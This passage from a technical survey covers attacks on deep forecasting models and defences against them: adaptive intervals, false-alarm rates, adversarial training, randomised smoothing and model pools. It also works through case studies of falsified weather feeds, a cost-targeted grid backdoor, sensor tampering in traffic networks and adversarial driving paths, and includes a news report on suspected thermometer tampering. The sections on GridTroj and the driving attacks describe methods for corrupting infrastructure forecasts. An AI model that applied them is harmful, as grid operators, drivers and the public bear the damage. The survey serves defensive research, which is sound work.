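In a test on stock volatility, the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% coverage for Fannie Mae through the 2008 financial crisis, while fixed intervals failed. But Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over 500 trading days, so a bad month could go unnoticed. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) simulated a sudden jump, and all six adaptive methods it compared temporarily lost coverage. These methods can widen their intervals only after the forecasts have started to miss.

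Intervals that meet the guarantee can also be useless. If α(t) starts at 0.1, 23 misses in a row would push it below zero, and the next interval would be infinitely wide. On half-hourly electricity demand from New South Wales, *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) reports 93.9% coverage for DtACI, a version that adapts to the size of the shift, but an infinite average width. Its median width was similar to the other methods', so only a small share of its intervals can have been infinite.

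Adaptive intervals also depend on accurate records of outcomes. If an attacker falsifies the meter readings both before and after the forecast, the intervals cover the false readings at the intended rate but may miss the true demand far more often.

### False alarms over a year

Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector that runs hourly raises about 88 false alarms over the 8,760 hours in a year, or one every four days. If there were two real attacks a year and the detector had a 90% chance of catching each, an average of only 1.8 of the roughly 89 alarms would be real, or 2%. For a utility that checks 370 customers separately every hour, the same rate produces about 89 false alarms a day.

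False alarm rates can be higher than intended. SITN was set to reject 1% of familiar recordings but rejected 1.5%, which would be 131 false alarms a year. In the spring simulation, the equations-based detector was set to a rate of 0.5% but reached 2.8%, or 245 false alarms a year instead of 44.

Requiring two alarms in a row would cut 88 false alarms to about one if successive checks were independent, but their windows overlap, so one odd reading can trigger both. Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% leaves about nine false alarms a year but misses more attacks. In the variance test on the weather grid, the higher threshold would reduce the chance of detecting a typical wind attack from 2.1% to 0.26%.

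## Training and smoothing forecasters to resist attack

An alarm warns the operator but does not improve the forecast, and a careful attacker may never trigger it. Two other defences make the forecast less sensitive to changes in the input window. Adversarial training adjusts the forecaster's weights using attacked windows, while randomised smoothing keeps the weights fixed and averages the forecasts from many noisy copies of the window.

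### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average error small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, looks for weights that keep the error small after an attacker has made it as large as possible:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), where the maximum is over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

PGD approximates the inner maximum. In one training step, the engineer runs PGD on each window in a batch against the current weights, then updates the weights to bring the forecasts from the attacked windows closer to the true outcomes. The next step needs new attacks because the weights have changed. Some teams save time by training on clean data first and using attacked windows only for fine-tuning, as in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*.

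Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so training against a ten-step attack takes roughly 11 times as much as ordinary training.

The defence can also make forecasts less accurate when there is no attack. Suppose a customer's demand varies around its average with a standard deviation of 5 kWh, and 90% of any departure from the average carries over to the next hour. The best forecast multiplies the latest departure by 0.9 and has a mean squared error of 4.75. An attacker who knows the outcome and can alter the latest reading by 3 kWh raises the error to 21.4. Lowering the multiplier to about 0.6 minimises the error under this attack, reducing it to 17.8. But the error without an attack rises to 7.0, because the forecaster now relies less on a reading that is usually right.

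Adversarial training does not always make real networks less accurate on clean data. Windmann and colleagues applied PGD training to five networks on each of four data sets and repeated the experiment three times. The average clean error, which started between roughly 0.3 and 0.75, changed by between −0.020 and +0.004. Attacked windows add variety to the training data, which can reduce overfitting. The team also chose each model's settings by its clean error, which favours mild forms of the defence.

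### Averaging over noisy copies

The smoothed forecaster is

g(x) = E[f(x + u)],

where u adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every reading. In practice, the operator averages the forecasts from N noisy copies. This takes N times the computing but requires neither retraining nor access to the weights.

Suppose a forecaster predicts 40 kWh if the last reading is below 50 and 60 kWh if it is above. Moving the reading from 49.9 to 50.1 shifts the forecast by 20 kWh. After smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the forecast is 40 + 20·Φ((x − 50)/σ), where x is the last reading and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same change now shifts the forecast by 1.6 kWh if σ is 1, and by 0.3 kWh if σ is 5. But the jump may be real, for instance because a machine switches on at that level. At a reading of 52, the original forecast is 60 kWh, and the smoothed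 forecast is 59.5 kWh if σ is 1 and 53.1 kWh if σ is 5.

For an output that always lies between 0 and B, smoothing comes with a guarantee, whatever the network inside:

g(x + δ) ≤ B · Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(x)/B) + ‖δ‖/σ)

The lower limit uses the same formula with a minus sign in place of the plus. If B is 100 kWh, the smoothed forecast is 50 kWh and σ is 5 kWh, changing one reading by 1 kWh can move the forecast no lower than 42 kWh and no higher than 58 kWh. Changing all 168 readings by 1 kWh gives a perturbation of length √168, or about 13 kWh, and the limits widen to 0.5 and 99.5 kWh, which exclude almost none of the possible forecasts. The limits are this wide because they must hold for every possible function with outputs between 0 and B.

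Smoothing does not change a linear forecaster, because the noise averages out and the smoothed forecaster g equals the original f. It therefore does not protect a forecaster whose output simply scales with its input from the rescaling attack.

Many forecasts have no natural upper limit. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive a guarantee that uses the variance C of the original model's output under the noise instead. The smoothed output cannot move by more than a tolerance τ as long as the perturbation's length is below

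R = σ · √log(1 + τ²/C)

With σ = 5, C = 4 and a tolerance of 5 kWh, R is 7.0 kWh. That would allow a change of 7.0 kWh to one reading or 0.54 kWh to each of 168. They also derive a tighter version that uses the length G of the smoothed model's gradient:

largest shift = √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R·G

For a linear forecaster, C equals σ²G², so the first term vanishes. In the example, G is then 0.4 and the radius grows to 12.5 kWh, which is the exact radius. Zhang and Frank tested their certificates on a network that estimates the rotation of handwritten digits, not on forecasts. The operator must estimate C and G from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. The guarantee limits how far the forecast can move from the model's clean prediction, but that prediction may be wrong.

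### Smoothing a distribution

Yoon and colleagues smooth a probabilistic forecaster by adding fresh noise to the input window before drawing each sampled future. The samples then come from a mixture of the forecasts for the noisy windows, which is usually wider than the original forecast. If each forecast has a standard deviation of 3 kWh and the noise makes their means vary with a standard deviation of 2 kWh, the mixture has a standard deviation of √(9 + 4), or about 3.6 kWh.

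Their guarantee concerns the Wasserstein distance, the average gap between the old and new quantiles. For very small perturbations, the distance per unit of perturbation length is at most

(1/σ) · ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr,

where G is now the cumulative distribution of the smoothed forecast and φ is the normal density. If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation s, the integral equals s and the limit is s/σ. With s = 6 and σ = 5, a small change to one reading can move the distribution by at most 1.2 times as much. A wide forecast therefore gets a weaker guarantee than a narrow one.

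Liu and colleagues, who attacked one series by altering others, give a limit for perturbations of any size. No cumulative probability can change by more than √d · ‖δ‖/σ, where d is the number of series. With ten series and their noise level of σ = 0.1, measured relative to each reading, a 3.2% change to a single reading raises this limit to 1, which is the most a probability can change anyway. The factor √d is unnecessary because a cumulative probability lies between 0 and 1, so the guarantee for bounded outputs already applies. That guarantee gives a limit of about 0.4 · ‖δ‖/σ, which is eight times tighter with ten series. Even this limit reaches 1 after a 25% change to one reading, and Liu and colleagues' attacks could change a reading by half the largest value in the window.

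### DeepAR under attack and after a false reading

Yoon and colleagues call a forecaster robust at a given window if every perturbation smaller than η moves the forecast for each future step by less than ε in Wasserstein distance. Their definition also covers a history that shifts forward in time. If a forecaster has predicted Monday's demand and the first hour's reading then arrives, the new forecast for the remaining hours should stay close to the old one. The size of the perturbation is the gap between the new reading and the forecaster's prediction for that hour. As with sensor faults, this stability is desirable only if the new reading is false.

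They also trained DeepAR on noisy data, multiplying every reading in the training series, both inputs and outcomes, by 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows total absolute error divided by total actual values for the last forecast step, averaged over ten runs. The attack budget of 0.8, if spread evenly, allows each reading to change by 7% to 11%.

| Data | Attack | No defence | Smoothing | Noise training | Both |
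|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | None | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| | 0.8 | 0.194 | 0.174 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| Daily series from the M4 competition | None | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| | 0.8 | 0.321 | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.130 |
| Road traffic | None | 0.183 | 0.229 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| | 0.8 | 0.367 | 0.340 | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| Electricity | None | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
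| | 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.255 | 0.255 |

Noise training accounted for most of the gain in robustness and also slightly improved forecasts on clean data. However, it provides no certified guarantee of robustness, and its benefit faded as attacks grew stronger. At an attack budget of 1.4, the noise-trained model's error on the M4 data was 0.493, higher than the undefended model's 0.442.

Smoothing alone reduced the error under attack by 7% to 14% on three data sets, but raised the error on clean traffic data by 25%. The noise was heavy, with a standard deviation equal to half of each reading. On the electricity data, the team used a fifth as much noise and smoothing had no effect, perhaps because the noise was too weak or the forecaster was nearly linear over that range.

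This was a fairer test than most because Yoon and colleagues computed the attack using futures sampled from the smoothed model, so it took the defence into account. But they used only 100 futures, and the added noise makes the gradient harder to estimate, so some of the gain may come from a less precise attack.

For shifted histories, they added noise to the new reading and to the predictions that DeepAR feeds back into itself, but not to the older window. They then falsified the new reading and measured how much the forecasts for later steps changed. When the new exchange rate was twice its true value, the forecasts changed by 15.0% without a defence, 10.1% with smoothing and 3.6% with noise training. On the electricity data, smoothing made no difference when the reading was doubled. It also made forecasts less consistent when the reading was correct, increasing the change from 1.7% to 4.4%.

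### Training against a learned attacker

PGD training searches for a new perturbation for every window. Liu and colleagues instead train the forecaster alongside an attacking network that generates perturbations in the same way as their probabilistic attack. They alternate between training the attacking network to push forecasts away from the true outcomes and training the forecaster to give those outcomes a high probability despite the perturbations, keeping the other model fixed each time. The attacking network could alter about five series and was trained without information about which series a later attacker would target.

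The table compares this defence with noise training and smoothing on electricity data. Liu and colleagues used the same ten-series DeepVAR model and weighted quantile loss as in their attack experiments, and applied smoothing on top of noise training.

| Attack | Series altered | No defence | Noise training | Smoothing | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
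| Deterministic | 1 | 0.341 | 0.295 | 0.283 | 0.299 |
| | 5 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.556 | 0.527 |
| | 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Probabilistic | 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| | 5 | 0.914 | 0.842 | 0.928 | 0.527 |
| | 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

When the probabilistic attack altered a single series, all three defences did worse than no defence. Training against the learned attacker helped most when the attack altered many series, but many of the differences are smaller than the reported margins. This defence could also help or hurt depending on the measure. When the deterministic attack altered nine series, training against the learned attacker lowered the quantile loss by 9% but raised the average percentage error of the point forecast from 101% to 125%.

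The defense did better on traffic, where the loss under the deterministic attack on nine series fell from 0.464 to 0.197. On Wikipedia page views, the loss under the same attack fell from 0.628 to 0.219, but the clean loss rose from 0.165 to 0.233. An operator who expects few attacks would probably not accept the higher clean loss.

Smoothing added little to noise training in either direction. Liu and colleagues define both of their attacks for an ordinary forecaster, without averaging over the smoothing noise. An attacker who averaged over it might do more damage.

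### Switching between models

A moving-target defence draws at random from a pool of models, so an attacker cannot prepare a perturbation for one fixed set of weights. Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) apply this to forecasting in *MorphStrata*. They copy a trained transformer several times, add random noise to one part of each copy, such as its attention layers, and then train every copy on attacked windows. For each forecast, the system picks some copies at random and averages their outputs.

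The headline result is for household appliances' energy use, with all values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.5, PGD raised the root mean squared error of a single undefended network to 3.86, but the pool's error was only 0.079. The undefended network's error is almost four times the whole range of the data, so capping its forecasts at plausible values would have prevented most of it. The pool's error barely changed as the budget grew from 0.1 to 0.5, even though a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move every reading by half its range. The pool may therefore be ignoring much of its input. Its error on clean data would help show whether it is, but the paper's tables give only errors under attack.

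The comparison also mixes the effects of switching and adversarial training, because the pool was adversarially trained and the single network was not. Comparing the pool with a single adversarially trained network would show how much the switching adds. Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained a separate pool for each type of attack and tested it on that same type, whereas a real defender would not know the type in advance.

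Results on other data were weaker. On electricity data, the pool reduced the error under PGD at the same budget from 0.396 to 0.220. On weather data from Jena, Germany, a one-step attack raised the pool's error to 0.303, compared with 0.159 for the undefended network. This attack was mostly random noise, because it shifted each reading by a random amount of up to 0.5 and then took a gradient step of only 0.02.

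Building a pool took 6 to 91 times as long as training the single network. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave testing against attackers who adapt to the pool for future work. An attacker who knew the pool could average gradients over its members, much as attackers of DeepAR average over sampled futures. Nguyen and colleagues did test their backdoor defence, TimeGuard, against an attack modified to evade it.

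*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) uses a similar pool and periodically renews it, but the pool protects the networks that detect false grid data, not the forecasters.

### Certificates for large models

Smoothing requires only a model's outputs, so an operator could in principle apply it to a pretrained forecaster by submitting, say, 1,000 noisy copies of each window. Zhang and colleagues attacked six pretrained forecasters but left adversarial training and certificates to future work. The results of Yoon and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues are for much smaller recurrent networks.

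Smoothing is harder to apply to weather models because its guarantees depend on the total length of the perturbation. The attack on GenCast changed more than ten million input values, with a standard deviation of 0.07 in normalised units, which gives a length of at least 220. Keeping ‖δ‖/σ at 1 would require smoothing noise with a standard deviation of 220 for every value, about 3,000 times that of the attack's own changes and enough to drown out any weather pattern. Less noise would preserve the weather but make the general guarantee vacuous. A useful certificate would have to use more information about the model, as the gradient version of Zhang and Frank does. Computation is another obstacle, since smoothing a two-day GenCast forecast with 1,000 copies would take 160,000 passes through the network.

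Work on certificates has gone further in the related task of predicting the paths of moving people and vehicles. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies smoothing without retraining the predictor. *TrajRS* (2026) certifies that a model's predicted paths for a pedestrian, either the best one or all of them, stay within a set distance of the true path. Because the certificate depends on the true path, an operator could compute it only after the pedestrian had walked that path.

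### Faults and changed conditions

*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security and points out that smoothing guarantees apply to additive perturbations. A sensor fault can be written as an addition to the true readings, but the addition is often very large. If demand cycles between 40 and 60 kWh and a meter freezes at the peak for a day, the perturbation has a length of 60 kWh, well above the certified radius of 7 or 12.5 kWh in the earlier example.

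Windmann and colleagues tested whether defences against small changes help with structured faults. They compared the ratio of worst-fault error to clean error with and without each defence. The table gives the lowest and highest average change in this ratio over three training runs. Negative values mean the defence helped.

| Defence | Air quality | Wind turbine | Electricity transformers | Road traffic |
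|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | −0.34 to −0.14 | −0.10 to −0.03 | about 0 | +0.01 to +0.02 |
| Noise training | −0.37 to −0.15 | −0.06 to −0.03 | about 0 | 0.00 to +0.01 |
| Smoothing | −0.04 to 0.00 | 0.00 to +0.01 | about 0 | −0.02 |
| Training on other faults | −0.22 to +0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | about 0 | −0.04 to −0.01 |

PGD training and noise training helped on the air quality and wind data, where noisy readings tended to do the most damage. In the air quality run with the smallest gain, PGD training cut the average ratio from 1.38 to 1.25, removing about a third of the extra error. On the transformer and traffic data, frozen sensors and gaps did more harm, and the same defences did not help. Training on faults related but not identical to the test faults consistently helped on the traffic data, but only slightly.

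Choosing a different model can help more than adding a defence. In one run on the air quality data, the transformer PatchTST had a ratio of 3.46, which PGD training reduced to 2.38. A version with other settings had a ratio of 1.33 without any defence, and its loss on clean validation data was only 0.7% higher. An operator could find such a version by testing several candidates on simulated faults.

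Windmann and colleagues excluded changes in the underlying process from their benchmark, and Yoon, Liu and Bhardwaj and their respective colleagues did not test their defences on them. Training against attack probably makes a forecaster respond less to such changes. If the customer in the first example opens a workshop and demand rises from 50 to 70 kWh, the ordinary forecaster predicts 68 kWh for the next hour and the adversarially trained one predicts 62. Both would still need some way of adapting to the new level, but the adversarially trained one would have to correct an error of 8 kWh rather than 2.

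## What attacks and shifts do to real forecasting systems

A wrong forecast does harm only if someone acts on it. To hurt a grid operator, false data must reach the forecasting model through a meter, a weather feed or the training set, and get past the operator's checks. The forecast must then change a decision, such as which power stations to start, and that decision must be hard to reverse by the time the true demand appears. Most attack studies measure only the change in the forecast, which is not a reliable measure of the harm.

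### What a 15 MW error costs

Suppose a town has two generators of 100 MW each. The first always runs. Each evening the operator decides whether to start the second for the next day's peak hour, which costs $5,000, and does so only if forecast demand exceeds 100 MW. If demand turns out higher than the running generators can supply, the operator has to cut some customers off, which costs those customers $10,000 per megawatt-hour. The forecast is wrong by 15 MW in every row of this table:

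| True demand | Forecast | Generators running | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 MW | 75 MW | 1 | $0 |
| 90 MW | 105 MW | 2 | $5,000 |
| 110 MW | 95 MW | 1 | $95,000 |
| 110 MW | 125 MW | 2 | $0 |

In the third row, customers lose 10 MWh, worth $100,000, and the operator saves the $5,000 start-up cost. Absolute and squared error are the same in all four cases. Once the forecast falls below 100 MW, a larger error does no further damage, so when demand is 110 MW, lowering the forecast by 11 MW causes the same shortage as lowering it by 60 MW.

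Operators hold spare capacity to guard against such errors. If this one planned for 10% more than the forecast, it would respond to a forecast of 95 MW by planning for 104.5 MW and starting the second generator. The precaution would waste $5,000 on days when the forecast is between 91 and 100 MW and one generator would have been enough.

Distribution shift can make a demand forecast too low or too high. AI weather models often underestimate record heat, and a demand forecast that assumes too mild a day will be too low when air conditioners leave little spare capacity. Demand fell during the 2020 lockdowns, so a model that had not adapted would have led operators to schedule too much generation, which wastes money but does not cause outages.

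### Falsified temperatures and electricity demand

In an early study, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) traced an attack from a weather feed to power cuts in a simulation based on Swiss demand. They trained three neural networks to forecast demand from past demand, the calendar and an online service's temperature forecasts for Swiss cities. The attacker could alter only the temperatures, by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C), and computed the changes either on a substitute forecaster or by querying the real one. The table gives the average percentage error of the demand forecast.

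| Forecaster | Clean | Attack through a substitute | Attack through queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The substitute was trained on the same data as the real forecaster, which favours the attacker. An attacker would also struggle to get unlimited queries to a utility's own model, although Chen and colleagues point out that companies such as SAS and Itron sell energy forecasting as a service.

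They then simulated an operator with seven generators, who chose a day ahead which ones to run and kept 3% of forecast demand in reserve. Demand was between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, so the reserve was less than 300 MW, while the attack could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 MW. Over ten weeks, the operator had to cut customers off on 19 days under the substitute attack and on 22 days under the query attack. On 60 days or more, demand also changed faster than the scheduled generators could follow. The study's table of these failures doesn't include results for clean forecasts. This omission matters most for the 60-day figure, which is so high that the generators may have been too slow even on days without an attack.

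Raising the forecast instead of lowering it had no effect other than higher costs. On the worst days, the extra cost was about a fifth of a normal day's costs.

The seven generators could supply 11,900 MW, more than demand ever reached, so a few hours' warning might have prevented many of the shortages. The simulated operator does not revise the forecast during the day, start a fast plant or buy power from abroad, but Switzerland has many hydroelectric plants that can start within minutes and strong grid connections to its neighbours. The 19 and 22 days are therefore better read as days when a real operator would have needed emergency measures than as days of blackouts.

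A companion paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), found that changing the temperature by only 1 °F could move the forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours. An operator could compare its temperatures with a second weather service's, but two uncompromised services may easily differ by a degree or two. Averaging the two feeds would be more reliable because it halves any change an attacker makes to one of them.

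### Wind power

Wind forecasts offer a physical standard for judging an attack, because engineers know how much power a turbine produces at each wind speed. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, limited their attacker to changes of about 0.5 m/s. On the power curve of a common German turbine, such a change should never alter output by more than 10% of capacity. These are the errors of two forecasters, as percentages of installed capacity:

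| | Single wind farm | All of Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.90% | 5.24% |
| Worst of 100 random changes | 13.01% | 5.22% |
| PGD | 15.30% | 46.18% |
| PGD, after adversarial training | 14.99% | 7.77% |

Unlike the attack on the single-farm model, the attack on the national model went far beyond what is physically possible. At Germany's 2021 capacity of 63.9 GW, an error of 46% is about 30 GW. The national model was more accurate than the single-farm model on clean data, and random changes did not harm it, so neither of the usual tests would have revealed the weakness.

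The number of inputs probably explains much of the difference. The single-farm model, an LSTM, takes one wind speed for each of the eight hours it forecasts, along with the farm's recent output, and the attacker could change only the wind speeds. The national model is an image network that takes five hourly weather maps of 100 by 85 points, so the attacker could change 42,500 values together. As in the linear example with 100 readings, many tiny changes can add up when the attacker chooses their signs.

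Heinrich and colleagues also tried to make the forecasts follow set shapes. They could make the national forecast rise, fall, stay flat or zigzag. For one example forecast for a single farm, they had to allow wind speed changes of about 10 m/s to do this, and the altered wind speeds then often had the same shape as the false forecast. A sound model should behave this way, because real wind with that pattern would have produced such output.

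Adversarial training nearly removed the national model's vulnerability to attack but raised its error on clean data from 5.24% to 6.22%. On 63.9 GW, that increase is about 0.6 GW, which the operator would have to cover with reserves even without an attack.

### A backdoor designed to raise costs

Earlier backdoors, such as BackTime, make a forecaster follow a pattern the attacker picked by hand. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, choose the pattern by how much damage it does to a local electricity network. To find when errors are most expensive, their attack, GridTroj, first scales the forecast up or down in one part of the day at a time and solves the network's scheduling problem again. It then searches past records for stretches of data that would do the most harm as forecasts, and adjusts the most harmful ones within physical limits. The trigger goes into the parts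 of the input that a clean forecaster relies on most when it predicts the time of day when errors are most expensive.

These tests used four standard simulated networks with 13 to 123 nodes. A transformer forecast one day ahead, an optimiser made a schedule from the forecast, and the simulation applied that schedule to the true values. The figures measure how far the result was above the best achievable with perfect foresight.

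| Task | Clean forecaster | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 46.2% | 59.9% | 87.3% |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Both, with electric car charging | 3.1% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 27.8% |

The voltage figures measure power losses and penalties for bad voltage, so they don't show how much electricity bills would rise. The economic dispatch results come closer: an optimal cost of $1,000 rose to $1,013 with ordinary forecast errors and to $1,185 with GridTroj. BackTime's hand-picked pattern already produced $120 of the increase. GridTroj did about a third more damage for each unit of change in the forecast, so ranking these attacks by forecast error would understate GridTroj's advantage.

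In one example, the backdoored forecaster predicted too much solar power, so the batteries did not charge enough beforehand. The operator had to buy power at peak prices and interrupt car charging in the evening. When the simulated operator could not limit car charging, the optimiser found no workable schedule.

In the simulation, one forecast sets the whole day's schedule. An operator who updated the schedule every hour would notice the missing sunshine and could recover part of the loss. The attacker must know how the network makes its schedules and be able to poison the training data and insert the trigger later. An insider or a supplier is more likely to meet these requirements than a stranger.

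### Traffic forecasts through a few sensors

Traffic forecasting models pass information between neighbouring roads, so false readings from a few sensors can affect forecasts for other roads. Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, attacked a graph neural network that predicts speeds at 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their attacker controls 10% of the sensors. Because the attacker does not know future speeds, the attack pushes the forecast away from a slightly randomised version of the model's own prediction. It also estimates the newest readings from older ones, because a live attacker would have to prepare the changes before those readings arrived.

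The mean absolute error rose from 1.98 to 6.13 miles per hour, an increase of 210%. The paper reports a degradation of 67.8% because it divides the increase by the error under attack instead of the clean error. The attack almost certainly worsened forecasts for other roads too, because if only the forecasts for the altered sensors had changed, their average error would have had to rise by more than 40 miles per hour.

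Choosing the sensors carefully made little difference, since the same attack on randomly chosen sensors gave an error of 5.90. An attacker who used a different network as a substitute still raised the error to 4.56. In Los Angeles, the best attack raised the error only from 6.35 to 7.94, and a simple attack on the best-connected sensors did almost as well.

Liu and colleagues let the attacker make large changes, moving each reading by up to 0.5 on a scale where speeds run from 0 to 1. If the highest speed is 70 miles per hour, a road where traffic is flowing freely at 65 can appear to be moving at 30. A good forecasting model should expect such a jam to affect nearby roads, so part of the measured damage comes from the model responding correctly to false data. *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2021) studies a more restricted attacker, who looks for the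 single weakest sensor and alters only that one.

None of this measures harm to drivers. A false forecast of a jam might send cars on a detour of a few minutes, and drivers who can see an empty road may ignore the advice. The harm would be greater if a city set its traffic lights automatically from the forecast.

### Predicting the path of another car

A self-driving car forecasts where nearby vehicles will go over the next few seconds. An attacker driving one of those vehicles can influence the forecast by how they drive, without tampering with any data. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) computed paths that a real car could follow and that would make the forecast less accurate. Each path stayed within 1 m of an ordinary one, with speed and acceleration in the normal range for the data.

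Over ten combinations of model and data set, the average error rose by 167%. In 62% of attacks, the prediction was off by more than 1.85 m, half the width of a lane, which is enough to make a car that is going straight appear to change lanes. The results on one set of urban data show how much depends on the conditions:

| Attack | Increase in average error | Off by more than half a lane |
|---|---|---|
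| One prediction, path altered by up to 1 m | 239% | 54% |
| One prediction, path altered by up to 0.2 m | 86% | 27% |
| Every prediction for 3 seconds, up to 1 m | 142% | 22% |

The last row matters most for safety because the self-driving car predicts again every half second and can correct a single mistake. Causing several wrong predictions in a row is harder because the same stretch of driving has to produce all of them, just as one meter reading has to work in many overlapping windows.

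Keeping the model secret would not help much. A search that used only the model's outputs did about as well as one that used gradients, because a short path has only a few pairs of coordinates. For TimesFM, by contrast, having the weights made attacks far more damaging.

In one simulated case, an attacker's car drove alongside the victim's car and altered its own path by at most 0.5 m. The victim's forecasting model placed the attacker's car 1.27 m too far to the left on average, as if it were changing lanes. The planning software would then brake at 12 m/s², which is harder than most cars can brake and a clear risk to anyone driving behind. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the attack in a simulator on Apollo 6.0, Baidu's self-driving software. Training on perturbed paths and smoothing them halved the braking to 6 m/s². A detector that looked for unsteady acceleration detected 88% of the attacks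 but also flagged 27% of normal driving, far too many false alarms for a car to brake or slow down at each one.

Later work has made the manoeuvres more realistic. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) built its attack around a model of how cars move and raised prediction error by more than 50%. In simulation, its attacks made the self-driving car leave the road or hit other vehicles. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) also constrains the attacking car's movements after the prediction, and adds an attack in which the forecast looks harmless even though a collision is coming. *DTP-Attack* (2026) works without gradients or knowledge of the model's internals.

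An attacker could cause a crash more simply by swerving or braking in front of the victim. The computed path looks more innocent afterwards, but following it requires software that can predict the surrounding traffic and steer to within centimetres. For now, these attacks are more useful to engineers than to attackers, because they reveal ordinary manoeuvres that a model predicts incorrectly.

### Stock predictions and trading losses

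Some stock predictors read social media posts along with prices. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) describes an attacker who quotes a genuine post and changes a word. In its example, a post announced that the mining company BHP was splitting off some assets, with details to be "filled in" on Tuesday. The attacker changed "filled in" to "exercised in", and adding the altered post to the input turned the prediction from positive to negative. The altered post stays close to the original, so it is likely to pass the filter that selects relevant posts, and a moderator would see only clumsy English. But one flipped prediction is weak evidence about a trading system that reads thousands of posts, where each post should carry less weight.

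Simulated trading losses, such as those in the attack on stock forecasts by Dang-Nhu and colleagues, are hard to translate into real money, partly because of trading costs. Suppose a strategy earns 1% on each ten-day trade before costs, and buying and selling cost 0.2% each, which leaves a profit of 0.6%. An attack that reduces the return by 0.7 percentage points leaves a profit of 0.3% if costs are ignored, but a loss of 0.1% once they are included. A simulation without costs therefore makes both the strategy and its resistance to attack look better than they are.

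An attacker may also earn little from misleading a fund. If a false signal makes the fund buy $1 million of a share with $500 million in daily trading, the price will hardly move, and an attacker who bought the share beforehand earns almost nothing. The attacker would do better if many funds used the same model and bought together. Other traders who saw no reason for the rise would then sell, which would limit the attacker's profit and may also limit the funds' losses. Tests on historical prices leave out both this reaction and the limits that trading firms put on the size of a position or a daily loss.

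### Deep forecasters in operation

Weather services have gone furthest in openly using deep forecasting models. ECMWF has run its AI model, AIFS, operationally since February 2025 and an ensemble version since July 2025, both alongside its physics-based model. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration followed in December 2025 with several AI-based global models, including an ensemble that combines AI and physics-based forecasts. Meteorologists can therefore compare AI and physics-based forecasts before they issue a warning. This comparison protects less against bad observations, because both kinds of model start from the same observations.

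Google Maps has used graph neural networks to estimate arrival times since at least 2021, and path prediction is a standard part of self-driving software such as Apollo. A human driver can keep a wrong arrival time from causing harm, but when a path prediction is wrong, a driverless car has to rely on its other safeguards, such as emergency braking and a minimum distance to other vehicles.

It is harder to establish which grid operators schedule power stations from deep forecasts, and how much their staff correct those forecasts by hand. The electricity experiments therefore describe systems that are plausible but not known to exist. The same is true of experiments on pretrained forecasters, because a subscription does not show whether a customer uses the forecasts to run a power grid or for a minor task such as ordering office supplies.

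### Suspected tampering at a Paris airport

In the clearest recent case of suspected tampering, the thermometer at Météo-France's weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly jumped by 4 to 5 °C on two evenings in April 2026, setting the day's high each time. Users of Polymarket, a prediction market, were betting on the daily high. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that a user won $14,000 on the first evening and a user won $20,000 on the second. Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system.

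On the second evening, the temperature reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Warming air by 5 °C lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, so the two changes fit a heat source near the sensor better than a falsified number in a database. Members of a weather forum speculated about a hairdryer, but nobody has confirmed the cause.

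Volunteers at Infoclimat, a French weather association, helped to expose the spikes. They noticed the first one the same evening, but a second followed nine days later. Polymarket then switched its Paris bets to a different airport.

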